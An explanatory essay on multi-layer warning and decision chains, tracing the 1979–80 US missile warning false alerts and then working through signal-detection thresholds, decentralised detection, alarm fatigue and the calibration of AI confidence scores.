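Manuals are enough for a first draft of the drawing but not for the final version, because crews skip steps, add phone calls and use procedures for purposes the manuals' writers never had in mind. The best check is to trace a well-logged incident through the drawing. Wherever people did something the drawing doesn't allow, the drawing is wrong. The US missile warning system of 1979–80 is a good test case because it raised several serious false alerts within eight months and many of the internal memos are now public.

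### Sensors and command posts

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the alerts for the Armed Services Committee, gives the fullest public description of the warning system. Infrared satellites watched for the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. PAVE PAWS radars looked for missiles launched from submarines off the east and west coasts, while the older Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) looked for intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The designers wanted two kinds of sensor because something that fools an infrared detector will seldom also fool a radar.

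Four command posts used the data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received all of it. The other three were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. They received the satellite and PAVE PAWS data directly and the rest only after NORAD had processed it. For a submarine attack, an officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD.

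| Layer | What it received | What it could set in motion | What it took to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD command post | Data from every sensor | A judgment that there was or wasn't a threat; fighter aircraft | The other posts saw what NORAD saw |
| Message computer at NORAD | Results from NORAD's main computers | Missile counts on the other posts' displays | Whatever went in came out unchanged |
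| SAC command post | Some sensors directly, the rest through NORAD | Bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft, engines running | A number on the NORAD display was NORAD's number |
| Pentagon command center | The same as SAC | Conferences among the posts | The same as SAC |
| Airborne command posts | Notice of a threat or a conference | Their own take-off | Notice meant that an attack was possible |
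| President | Whatever a conference passed up | Retaliation | Officers had checked the warning |

The last column is inferred from how the equipment and the rules worked. It is the most important column for an analyst to fill in, because its first four entries all proved false in June 1980.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine-launched missile takes less time and could destroy many of the sensors and command posts. An earlier radar network had given only three to seven minutes' warning of launches off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary.

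The diagram doesn't show who maintained each part. Hart and Goldwater found that one Air Force command managed the sensors, another the communications and a third the command post in the mountain, while a fourth developed new equipment. They saw no sign that this division had contributed to the alerts, but it meant that nobody below the top of the Air Force was responsible for the whole system.

### Three levels of conference

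When an indication was ambiguous, the four posts conferred. The senators described three levels of conference and counted those held at each level from January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | What followed from convening it | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Evaluation of the data | 3,703 routine, and 147 to evaluate possible threats |
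| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to help forces survive, including readying airborne command posts | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | Decisions on a response | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences and the 147 conferences on possible threats are separate groups, totaling 3,850. Officers held a routine conference whenever a sensor picked up a harmless heat source or launch, or when someone repositioned a sensor and odd readings might follow, so the 3,703 is not a count of serious false alarms. There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Conferences on possible threats took place about twice a week.

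The drop from 3,850 doubtful signals to four in the table is a poor measure of how well the system filtered out false signals, because every one of the 3,703 routine conferences began with a real physical event or a change to a sensor, not with an error inside NORAD's own computers. NORAD told the senators that such computer errors happened perhaps two or three times a year, and it had kept no record of them before June 1980. Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with such an error. The other two began with a falling rocket body and a real Soviet test launch.

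The count of four threat assessment conferences also needs qualifying. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, listed a fifth, on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo of the same day, put the alert below that level. The count also depends on the period covered. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) recorded a computer error on 21 June 1978 that had led to the third such conference of that year. William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and the Pentagon connected him to these conference calls whenever they began.

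### Where practice left the rules

Odom's memos are the best evidence of how the conferences ran. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, he joined a threat assessment conference about a submarine-launched missile predicted to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. One of three West Coast radars had reported it with high confidence. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the memo he sent Brzezinski later that day, says the Pentagon duty officer "technically" should have started a NUCFLASH conference, a different kind of call, to bring in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing, so he let them sleep. Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence and to wonder how to use the four or five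 minutes that remained.

The events of this one night contradict a map drawn from the senators' report in three places. First, the report's three levels omit a type of conference that the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) confirms existed. Second, the Chairman was supposed to join threat assessment conferences but was apparently not on the line. Third, an officer chose not to take a step that the rules required. His judgment was good, since the radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit. But anyone who assumed that the President's advisers would be awake by that stage would have been wrong.

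Under the written rules, the NORAD commander also decided whether a possible threat justified a threat assessment conference. But an officer at the Pentagon convened the conference on 9 November 1979 and again on 3 June 1980.

A log can also show which trigger sets off which action. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to the times in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), SAC changed its readiness at 21:30. The conference convened at 21:32, and in the same minute the national airborne command post, an aircraft kept ready for the President, began to roll. The conference ended five minutes later. The bombers therefore did not wait for the conference but had their own trigger, which ran in parallel.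 The command aircraft's movement appears to have been tied to the conference.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's main display showed a mass missile attack generated from a test scenario. Press reports at the time blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape. But according to the National Security Archive, technicians were running attack-simulation software to test the computers, and it crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened.

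In his report to Carter, which reached Brzezinski under cover of Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown acknowledged that the attack looked convincing enough that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was spurious. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had doubts within sixty seconds, because their direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing. NORAD found inconsistencies after about a minute. By Brown's account, the threat assessment conference resolved the matter in under six minutes, and no nuclear forces changed their alert status. In the meantime, ten fighters and the national airborne command post had taken off, the command post without the President or the Defense Secretary aboard.

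Other accounts are less reassuring than Brown's. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told the President the opposite, and he was in a better position to know, though he also had a reason to reassure the President.

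On a diagram of the control structure, the weak point would have been a single arrow from the test computer to the live display. NORAD had already noticed this weakness, and its officers told Senator Hart that they had recommended an isolated computer for testing but that the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alert, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer without first warning everyone concerned, and NORAD built a separate test facility away from the mountain. Brown also told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

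### 3 June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other three posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A small computer called a communications multiplexer assembled the messages after the main computers had finished their analysis. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began to fail and occasionally changed some of the zeros to twos. The twos appeared at random posts and in random spaces.

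The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate center's showed 9,000. Everyone took it for an anomaly, and NORAD began a technical inquiry. Six days later the fault returned and lasted half an hour. The times below combine those in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, with a NORAD staff officer's chronology in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*. The timeline starts at about 2:26 a.m., Washington time.

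| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and moments later 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC's controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon the display shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
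| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command starts to launch its airborne command post |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD near the start of the alert, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. NORAD also had no display of the data it was sending out, so it could not see what SAC was seeing.

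SAC's controller sent the crews out because his instructions required it on any indication of attack. The rule had a good reason, which Brown (1980) explained to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. It later trusted its warning system enough to keep them on the ground, which was safer but meant that crews had to react to every warning, however unlikely. SAC's display soon cleared, and its commander had the engines shut down but kept the crews in their aircraft.

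Each of these arrangements was defensible. Reusing the attack format for line tests was efficient, a NORAD command post that watched the sensors had no obvious need to check its own outgoing messages, and the bomber rule replaced something riskier. Combined with one faulty chip, they led bomber crews to prepare for takeoff in response to a warning that no sensor had given.

The Pentagon's response is stranger. According to Hart and Goldwater, all four posts were already convinced during the display conference that the data were false, yet the duty officer then moved up a level. The senators say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That may be generous, since Brown's memo describes an ordinary upgrade, at which the conference asked NORAD for its assessment. But a display conference could end whenever NORAD's commander judged that there was no threat,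 so the officer had a way to end the incident without moving up a level and for some reason did not use it.

The higher conference triggered routine steps. Pacific Command began to launch its airborne command post because the conference had convened, without needing further evidence. The aircraft took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. The man who called the conference meant it as a way to close the matter, but everyone whose checklist it triggered took it as a signal to prepare to survive an attack, much as "ready" had two meanings for the Patriot batteries.

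A Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter had read it records that the crew of the national airborne command post near Washington "automatically initiated" preparations for an emergency launch and taxied into position. By then the Pentagon's screens no longer showed the submarine missiles, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. This aircraft stopped because someone with the authority to call it back was watching it, whereas in effect no one could call back the other aircraft, at least for those few minutes.

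### 6 June and the corrections

NORAD could not find the fault at first. Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that the mysteries had "sufficiently disturbed Defense" for it to order a review of the whole system. Programmers meanwhile installed a software trap to catch any repeat of the error, and NORAD ran its computers in the configuration of 3 June to try to reproduce it. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not catch it at once. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and two minutes later crews again ran to their aircraft.

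This time the Pentagon's conference lasted about two minutes and was not escalated. SAC stayed on alert for about 13 more minutes while false numbers kept appearing. Everyone involved knew that the system had shown false missiles three days earlier, but the bomber rule had not changed and was still triggered by the display.

Hart and Goldwater singled out four corrections, and each one alters a different part of the drawing.

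1. New programs traced each message through its preparation, to make sure that what left NORAD matched what had gone in. The message computer's assumption became a check.
2. NORAD's command post gained a display of what it was sending to the others. This was the missing return arrow.
3. The line test received a format of its own, which reported the state of the circuit and had no space for missiles. Any message that did contain missile counts now set off an alert at NORAD.
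4. SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. Budura's summary of the new rule is that SAC would not act until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the direct data supported it.

Only the fourth would have helped against a fault nobody had anticipated, because it does not depend on where the false number comes from. It is also the only one with an obvious drawback. Comparing takes time, so a rule that keeps bombers from responding to a false alarm also makes it slightly more likely that a real attack catches them on the ground. That trade-off is part of choosing thresholds.

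NORAD also moved to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which lacked some of the displays it used for detailed assessment. A permanent voice line linked the posts, so that one could tell another to disregard its screen. The Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences. The new rules didn't immediately reach everyone in a usable form. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report of 14 June, describes a clarifying message on 12 June and a conference call the next day to make sure that all commands understood the interim procedures. During that week, a map drawn from the new instructions would have shown procedures that crews were not yet following.

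One flaw in the chain also remained after the corrections. SAC's two displays appeared to give separate readings of the same data, but the computers behind them did not process it identically. Bowsher (1985), then head of the GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the same input could therefore lead to different assessments. The Air Force had known this since 1980, and about half the differences remained. Bowsher added that false events were still occurring.

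### How close was it?

The senators concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people had recognized the machines' errors. They were right on the narrow question of how close war was. No missile attack conference met on either day in June, no sensor reported a launch, and a bomber crew that has started its engines still needs many further orders before flying to a target.

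Officials sounded less calm on other occasions. Brown told Carter on 7 June that he considered the situation "very serious". The GAO wrote in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". None of these statements directly contradicts the senators, since a crisis or a premature take-off is not a nuclear war, but either could lead to one.

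Hart and Goldwater gave three reasons why officers recognized so quickly that the June data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each post saw different numbers. The last two were luck, because they came from the way this chip happened to fail. If a fault had sent the same plausible attack to every post, the lack of sensor detections would have been the only one of these reasons left. The simulation of November 1979 came close to that, because the attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. Sagan was more worried, according to the National Security Archive. He thought officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if Soviet test launches had coincided with the false data, or if the two countries had been in a political crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer,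 pointed to an option added to the war plans in the late 1970s to fire while an attack was still on its way, which left less time for confirmation.

It is uncertain how close the warning came to reaching the President. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, recalled that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the calls better. If it is right, officials were still passing up by telephone a warning that the command posts had dismissed within minutes, using a route that the senators' three levels do not include.

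The senators also asked whether controllers who had coped with stray data could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first, and Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a true one. A map of the American chain also leaves out the Soviet side. Soviet officers had their own sensors and displays, which could show American bombers starting their engines. After the November alert Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter of "a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether the next false alert might set off a chain reaction between the two warning systems, a US defence official would not rule it out, replying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

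## Setting alarm and action thresholds across several layers

After June 1980, SAC accepted a slightly slower response to a real attack in return for fewer false starts. Every threshold involves this kind of trade-off. For a single layer, a short formula gives the best compromise. The same formula applies to each layer of a chain, but some of its quantities then depend on what the other layers do. Several people can therefore each set a threshold correctly and still produce a bad chain.

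### One layer

*Signal detection theory* applies to a layer that must classify what it observes as hostile or harmless, using evidence that fits both to some degree. For example, a missile descends steeply and fast, but a Tornado jet returning to base sometimes does too. The four possible outcomes are a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

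Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, calculate the value of a threshold by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the four results. The total is highest when the layer acts on an observation if

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

- *L* is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing this evidence from a hostile object divided by the probability of seeing it from a harmless one.
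- *p* is the *base rate*, the probability that the object is hostile before anyone looks at the evidence. (1 − p)/p is therefore the odds against a threat.
- *F* is the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act on a harmless object than to leave it alone.
- *M* is the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to ignore a hostile object than to act on it.

Suppose 10 tracks in 10,000 are hostile, so the odds against any one track being hostile are 999 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the layer should act only on evidence that is at least 999 times more likely to come from a hostile object than from a harmless one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio of about ten is enough.

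How many errors remain depends on how well the sensor separates the two classes. For illustration, give every track a score, let the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, and put the two averages three standard deviations apart, which is a fairly good sensor. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives the threshold that gets the most answers right under these conditions. With the two costs added to that formula, the results for 10,000 tracks are:

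| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed to act | Hostile tracks caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 times as high | 10 | 7.7 | 117 |
| 1,000 times as high | 1 | 9.3 | 668 |

The first row shows the most accurate layer possible with this sensor. It is right about 99.91 per cent of the time, yet it misses about eight attacks in ten. A layer that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure when threats are rare.

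Designers usually set thresholds near the bottom of the table. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in almost all safety-related workplaces, where designers set alarm thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal triggers an alarm. This is often right for a layer that only prompts someone else to take a look, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an officer's attention, while a miss may lead to the loss of a city.

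### Rare threats among many harmless objects

Most people underestimate the share of alarms that will be false when the base rate of real attacks is low. Suppose the air defences in Iraq in 2003 had raised a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of friendly sorties, a rate that would be impressive in an acceptance test. Over 41,000 sorties, that would have meant 41 false alarms. There were nine real missiles, so even if the system had caught them all, 41 of its 50 alarms would have been false. For half the alarms to be real, it could have raised only one false alarm in about 4,600 sorties.

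Car designers face the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will usually be wrong when it sounds, because collisions are rare.

The rate also needs a unit. A battery observes an aircraft many times during a flight, and several batteries may observe the same aircraft, which is why the Defense Science Board counted possible observations in the millions. If each sortie gave 50 separate chances for a false alarm, a rate of 0.1 per cent *per observation* would mean about 2,050 false alarms. In practice the number would be smaller, because whatever makes an aircraft look like a missile on one radar sweep tends to persist on the next. But if a specification gives a false alarm rate without its unit, the rate could be out by a factor of 50, and nobody comparing it with the requirement would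 notice.

### Three layers, 10,000 tracks

The usual response to a high false alarm rate is to have someone check the alarms. Suppose the same 9,990 harmless tracks and 10 hostile ones go through a sensor, a crew and a headquarters, each of which must pass a track before anyone fires. The sensor passes 1 per cent of harmless tracks and 99 per cent of hostile ones. The crew passes 5 per cent of harmless tracks and 95 per cent of hostile ones, and the headquarters passes 10 per cent and 95 per cent.

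The table shows what remains after each layer in three versions of the chain. In the first, the layers judge independently. In the second, the crew and the headquarters trust the sensor, so the crew passes 80 per cent of the harmless tracks that reach it and the headquarters passes 90 per cent. In the third, the layers are independent again, but each passes harmless tracks at twice the rate it did in the first.

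| After | Harmless, independent layers | Harmless, trusting layers | Harmless, doubled rates | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 10 |
| Sensor | 99.9 | 99.9 | 199.8 | 9.9 |
| Crew | 5.0 | 79.9 | 20.0 | 9.4 |
| Headquarters | 0.5 | 71.9 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The independent chain works well, firing wrongly about once for every 18 hostile tracks it engages. The trusting chain fires wrongly 72 times, or 144 times as often, although both chains use the same sensor and have three layers of review on the organisation chart.

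Doubling all three rates multiplies the number of wrong shots by eight. No single office would see the eightfold increase, because each could report only a small rise in its own figure. The sensor's owner might loosen a filter after an exercise in which the sensor missed something, the crew might get a shorter time limit, and the headquarters might lose an experienced officer.

The last column shows why they keep being asked to loosen. Three good layers together miss about 11 per cent of real threats (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95), and a fourth that passed 95 per cent would raise this to 15 per cent. A commander who finds 11 per cent unacceptable might ask the crew and the headquarters to pass 98 per cent of hostile tracks each, which cuts the misses to 5 per cent. If bell curves like those above describe both layers, the crew must then pass about 11 per cent of harmless tracks and the headquarters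 about 19 per cent. Wrong shots roughly quadruple, from 0.5 to about 2.1. That may be a reasonable trade-off for halving the misses in a war with many missiles, but it is a poor one where nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

The table also shows the base rate of hostile tracks changing from layer to layer. Only one track in 1,000 is hostile at the sensor, but in the independent chain about 65 per cent of those that reach headquarters are. An officer there who has learned from experience to trust these tracks is therefore right to do so. If the two layers below then double their false-alarm rates, the share falls to 32 per cent, and the officer's threshold becomes wrong even though nothing at headquarters has changed.

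### When one signal counts as two

Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied. In the independent chain, approval by the sensor has a ratio of 99 (99 per cent divided by 1 per cent), approval by the crew 19 and approval by the headquarters 9.5. Their product is about 17,900. With starting odds of 999 to 1 against a track being hostile, one that passes all three layers is 95 per cent likely to be hostile.

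In the trusting chain, the crew passes 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 80 per cent of the harmless ones it receives, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.19. The headquarters' approval has a ratio of 1.06. Together they raise the odds that a track is hostile by a quarter, whereas the independent layers raised them 180-fold. A track with all three approvals is 11 per cent likely to be hostile. The log would show three approvals in both cases.

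Counting a signal twice is the extreme form of this. If the second report only repeats the first, as the missing IFF reply did in the Tornado case, its ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's judgment. A human approval can add just as little evidence. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, which found that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This finding is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account of an automatic launch. On either account, the last human step added almost no evidence about what the object was.

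The outcome depends on how often the crew passes harmless tracks that the sensor has already passed as hostile, with the sensor's verdict on the screen. These tracks are harder to judge because they looked hostile to begin with, and the verdict makes people more inclined to agree (automation bias). Testing the crew on a random sample of harmless tracks would therefore give a misleadingly low 5 per cent. An analyst can get the right figure by replaying the sensor's past false alarms to the crew, mixed with real threats.

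### Thresholds that are best separately and poor together

The formula for one layer treats the harm from a false alarm as given. In a chain, the harm from a false alarm at the sensor depends on how the later layers respond to it. If the crew and the headquarters are independent, they stop all but 0.5 per cent of the harmless tracks they receive, so the expected harm is 0.5 per cent of a shootdown, plus some wasted time. If they trust the sensor, the expected harm is 72 per cent of a shootdown. Ignoring the wasted time, the sensor's correct threshold is 144 times higher in the second case, so its designer cannot work out the threshold from the sensor's data alone.

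Engineers have studied this problem since the early 1980s as *decentralised detection*. In the basic model, several sensors each make an observation and send a short message, such as "hostile" or "harmless", to a fusion centre that makes the final decision. Tsitsiklis's review, *Decentralized Detection*, shows that if the sensors' errors are independent given the true state, each should compare a likelihood ratio with a threshold, just as a lone sensor would. But the right threshold for each sensor depends on the thresholds of all the others.

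A designer can adjust one sensor's threshold at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single change helps. The resulting thresholds are *person-by-person optimal*, meaning that each is the best choice given the others. The best possible set of thresholds always has this property, but much worse sets can have it too. Tsitsiklis explains that the test covers only changes to one threshold at a time, so it can't rule out an improvement from changing several at once.

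The first paper on the subject, by Tenney and Sandell in 1981, gives an example in which two identical detectors each judge whether a target is present. The cost is 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and some larger number if both are wrong. Suppose the larger number is 100, a target is equally likely to be present or absent, and each detector reads the situation correctly 90 per cent of the time. If both report what they observe, the average cost is 1.18 (0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 100). If one always reports "present" and the other always reports "absent", exactly one is wrong every time and the cost is 1. Both arrangements are person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither detector can lower the cost by changing only its own rule, yet the better one ignores the evidence. Dong and Kam (2021), in *Parallel decision fusion with local constraints*, describe detectors set up like this as otherwise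 having no value at the local level, and show that a designer who also requires reasonable performance from each detector can reach a compromise between local and system performance.

Tsitsiklis called the cost function in this example somewhat artificial, and it is. No air force would buy a detector that always gave the same answer. The underlying problem appears in more ordinary chains, though. Suppose that a battery and its headquarters can each either check tracks strictly or pass everything, that both must pass a track before anyone fires, and that a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrong shot. A strict battery passes 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 0.05 per cent of harmless ones. A strict headquarters, which has less detailed data, passes 90 per cent and 0.08 per cent. With the same 10,000 tracks:

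| Who checks strictly | Misses | Wrong shots | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery only | 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Headquarters only | 1.0 | 8 | 28 |
| Both | 1.45 | 0.004 | 29 |
| Neither | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |

Suppose the chain starts in the second row. If the battery's commander also checked strictly, the total would rise from 28 to 29. If the headquarters relaxed its checking instead, the total would rise to 9,990. Each is right not to change alone, so the chain stays at nearly twice the first row's total, which they can reach only by changing together. A review that examines the layers one at a time would approve both settings.

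Identical sensors should not always use identical thresholds, and the better of two decision-makers should not always have the final word. In many cases the better decision-maker should decide last, but *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment* shows that this depends on the base rate and on how much the two can tell each other. According to Tsitsiklis, performance is poor when layers form a long chain and each passes a short message to the next, as in a warning chain. A plausible reason is that each yes-or-no message leaves out how close the call was, and later layers cannot recover that information.

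How much this hurts performance in practice is less clear. Tsitsiklis reported that numerical experiments with identical sensors often found little or no loss from using equal thresholds. Real command chains have unlike layers with dependent errors, and the theory helps much less there because the general problem is intractable without independence. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) notes that most research still adjusts one sensor at a time and that only a limited number of studies look for the best joint solution.

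If each layer in a chain of three has 100 possible settings, there are a million combinations, and a computer can try them all quickly. It is harder to learn how each layer behaves when its neighbours change, which takes the kind of replay described above, and to find someone with the authority to change all three layers at once.

### What repeated false alarms do to the next layer

So far each layer has had fixed pass rates. But people adapt, and a layer that receives mostly false alarms may respond less to all alarms, which would undo the fail-safe approach. Suppose the sensor's owner lowers its threshold so that it catches 99.9 per cent of hostile tracks instead of 99. If the extra false alarms reduce the crew's response to real threats from 95 per cent to 94.1, the crew responds to no more attacks than before, and any further drop means it responds to fewer.

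Experiments on whether people do respond less have had mixed results. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task that resembled flying while watching for traffic conflicts with the help of an alert. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less and did better at the tracking task. This suggests that ignoring a poor alarm frees attention for other work and may be a sensible choice for the person making it.

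*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested road hazard warnings given as speech or sounds. When the warnings included false alarms, participants ignored them in both the high-reliability and the low-reliability conditions. According to the paper, this conflicts with earlier studies in which participants complied more with more reliable warnings, while other simulator studies found similar compliance at very different false alarm rates. In one earlier study, drivers with an unreliable system suffered less when it missed something, because they had stopped relying on it.

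The best evidence against a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alerts dull the response to true ones, comes from professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts warning controllers at five US facilities that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or react to them later. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

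That last finding probably explains the rest. The controllers were already watching the traffic and did not need the alarm to tell them about a conflict. That is not true of a missile crew that can see little apart from the machine's symbol. The false alert rate of 47 per cent was also moderate for the field. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African airspace over 11 months to be false. The earlier result may not hold where 99 per cent of alerts are false.

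The largest study concerns people who mostly could not see the threat for themselves. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to compare movement minute by minute before and after each of more than 3,000 air alerts from March to September 2022. People moved quickly to shelter at first, but their response had weakened considerably by the last three months.

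The study found that the response to alerts fell fastest where people had recently spent the most time under alert, which points to fatigue. It found little support for several harmless explanations. People do not seem to have been going underground instead of running, because their phones' altitude dropped after alerts early in the war but hardly changed after later ones. Staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised, does not seem to explain the decline either, since it was almost the same for phones at least 100 metres from home. The response also fell where alerts were of higher quality, so people had not simply learned that local alerts were unreliable.

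If that is right, cutting false alarms will not fully restore the response, because long exposure to *true* alarms also weakens it. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that the public's response prevented 35 to 45 per cent of potential civilian casualties, and that another 8 to 15 per cent of the observed casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. On days when the government also sent special nationwide warnings, the response nearly doubled, though such warnings would presumably lose their effect too if they became routine. Civilians deciding whether to leave a flat differ greatly from a trained crew under orders, but the study gives a reason to measure response at the end of a long deployment as well as after training.

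### Thresholds that move with the alert level

A crisis raises the probability *p* that an ambiguous track is hostile, which lowers the threshold given by the formula, so a crew would be making a mistake if it kept its peacetime threshold in wartime. If *p* rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the odds against a threat fall from 999:1 to 99:1, and the evidence needed to act falls about tenfold.

Problems arise when every layer makes the same adjustment without allowing for the others. Loosening the sensor's threshold raises the proportion of harmless tracks among those the crew sees, which is a reason for the crew to loosen its own threshold *less* than the change in *p* alone would suggest. But alert rules are usually written separately for each layer, and a single intelligence report can lower all the thresholds at once. If the report is wrong and leads each of the three layers to double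 its pass rate for harmless tracks, the chain produces eight times as many wrong shots even though the threat has not increased.

False alarms can also raise the alert level. A crew that sees two doubtful tracks in an hour may conclude that an attack is under way and accept the third as real on weaker evidence, though the same interference may have caused all three. This is another way of counting one signal twice. Whoever sets the alert level therefore needs evidence other than the tracks it will be used to judge.

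The consequences of an error can change as well as the probabilities. Brookings describes a proposal by Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, to let unmanned systems take more risk and practise "tactical patience", moving closer or waiting for a better look before anyone fires. In the formula, this lowers *M*. Soldiers in a battery have good reason to fire early at an apparent anti-radiation missile, but if only a machine is at risk, the threshold for firing can be far higher. The argument is weaker for a radar that protects a city, because losing the radar exposes the people behind it.

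The US Army has since made the threshold depend on the type of target. According to Brookings, the Army's air-defence manual allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose the mode and typically uses automatic. The distinction is sensible because these missiles leave less time to respond. But the rule depends on how the computer classifies the target, and in 2003 it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the manual-only rule would have covered neither. When one threshold determines which later threshold applies, an error at the first can exempt a friendly aircraft from the safeguard intended for it.

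### AI confidence scores

When an AI model classifies tracks, the threshold for alerting a person is often a confidence score between 0 and 1 that someone has to choose. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a 99 per cent chance that a track is hostile only if the model is *calibrated*, which means that 99 per cent of the tracks with that score are hostile. Calibration depends on the base rate of hostile tracks in the data used to check it.

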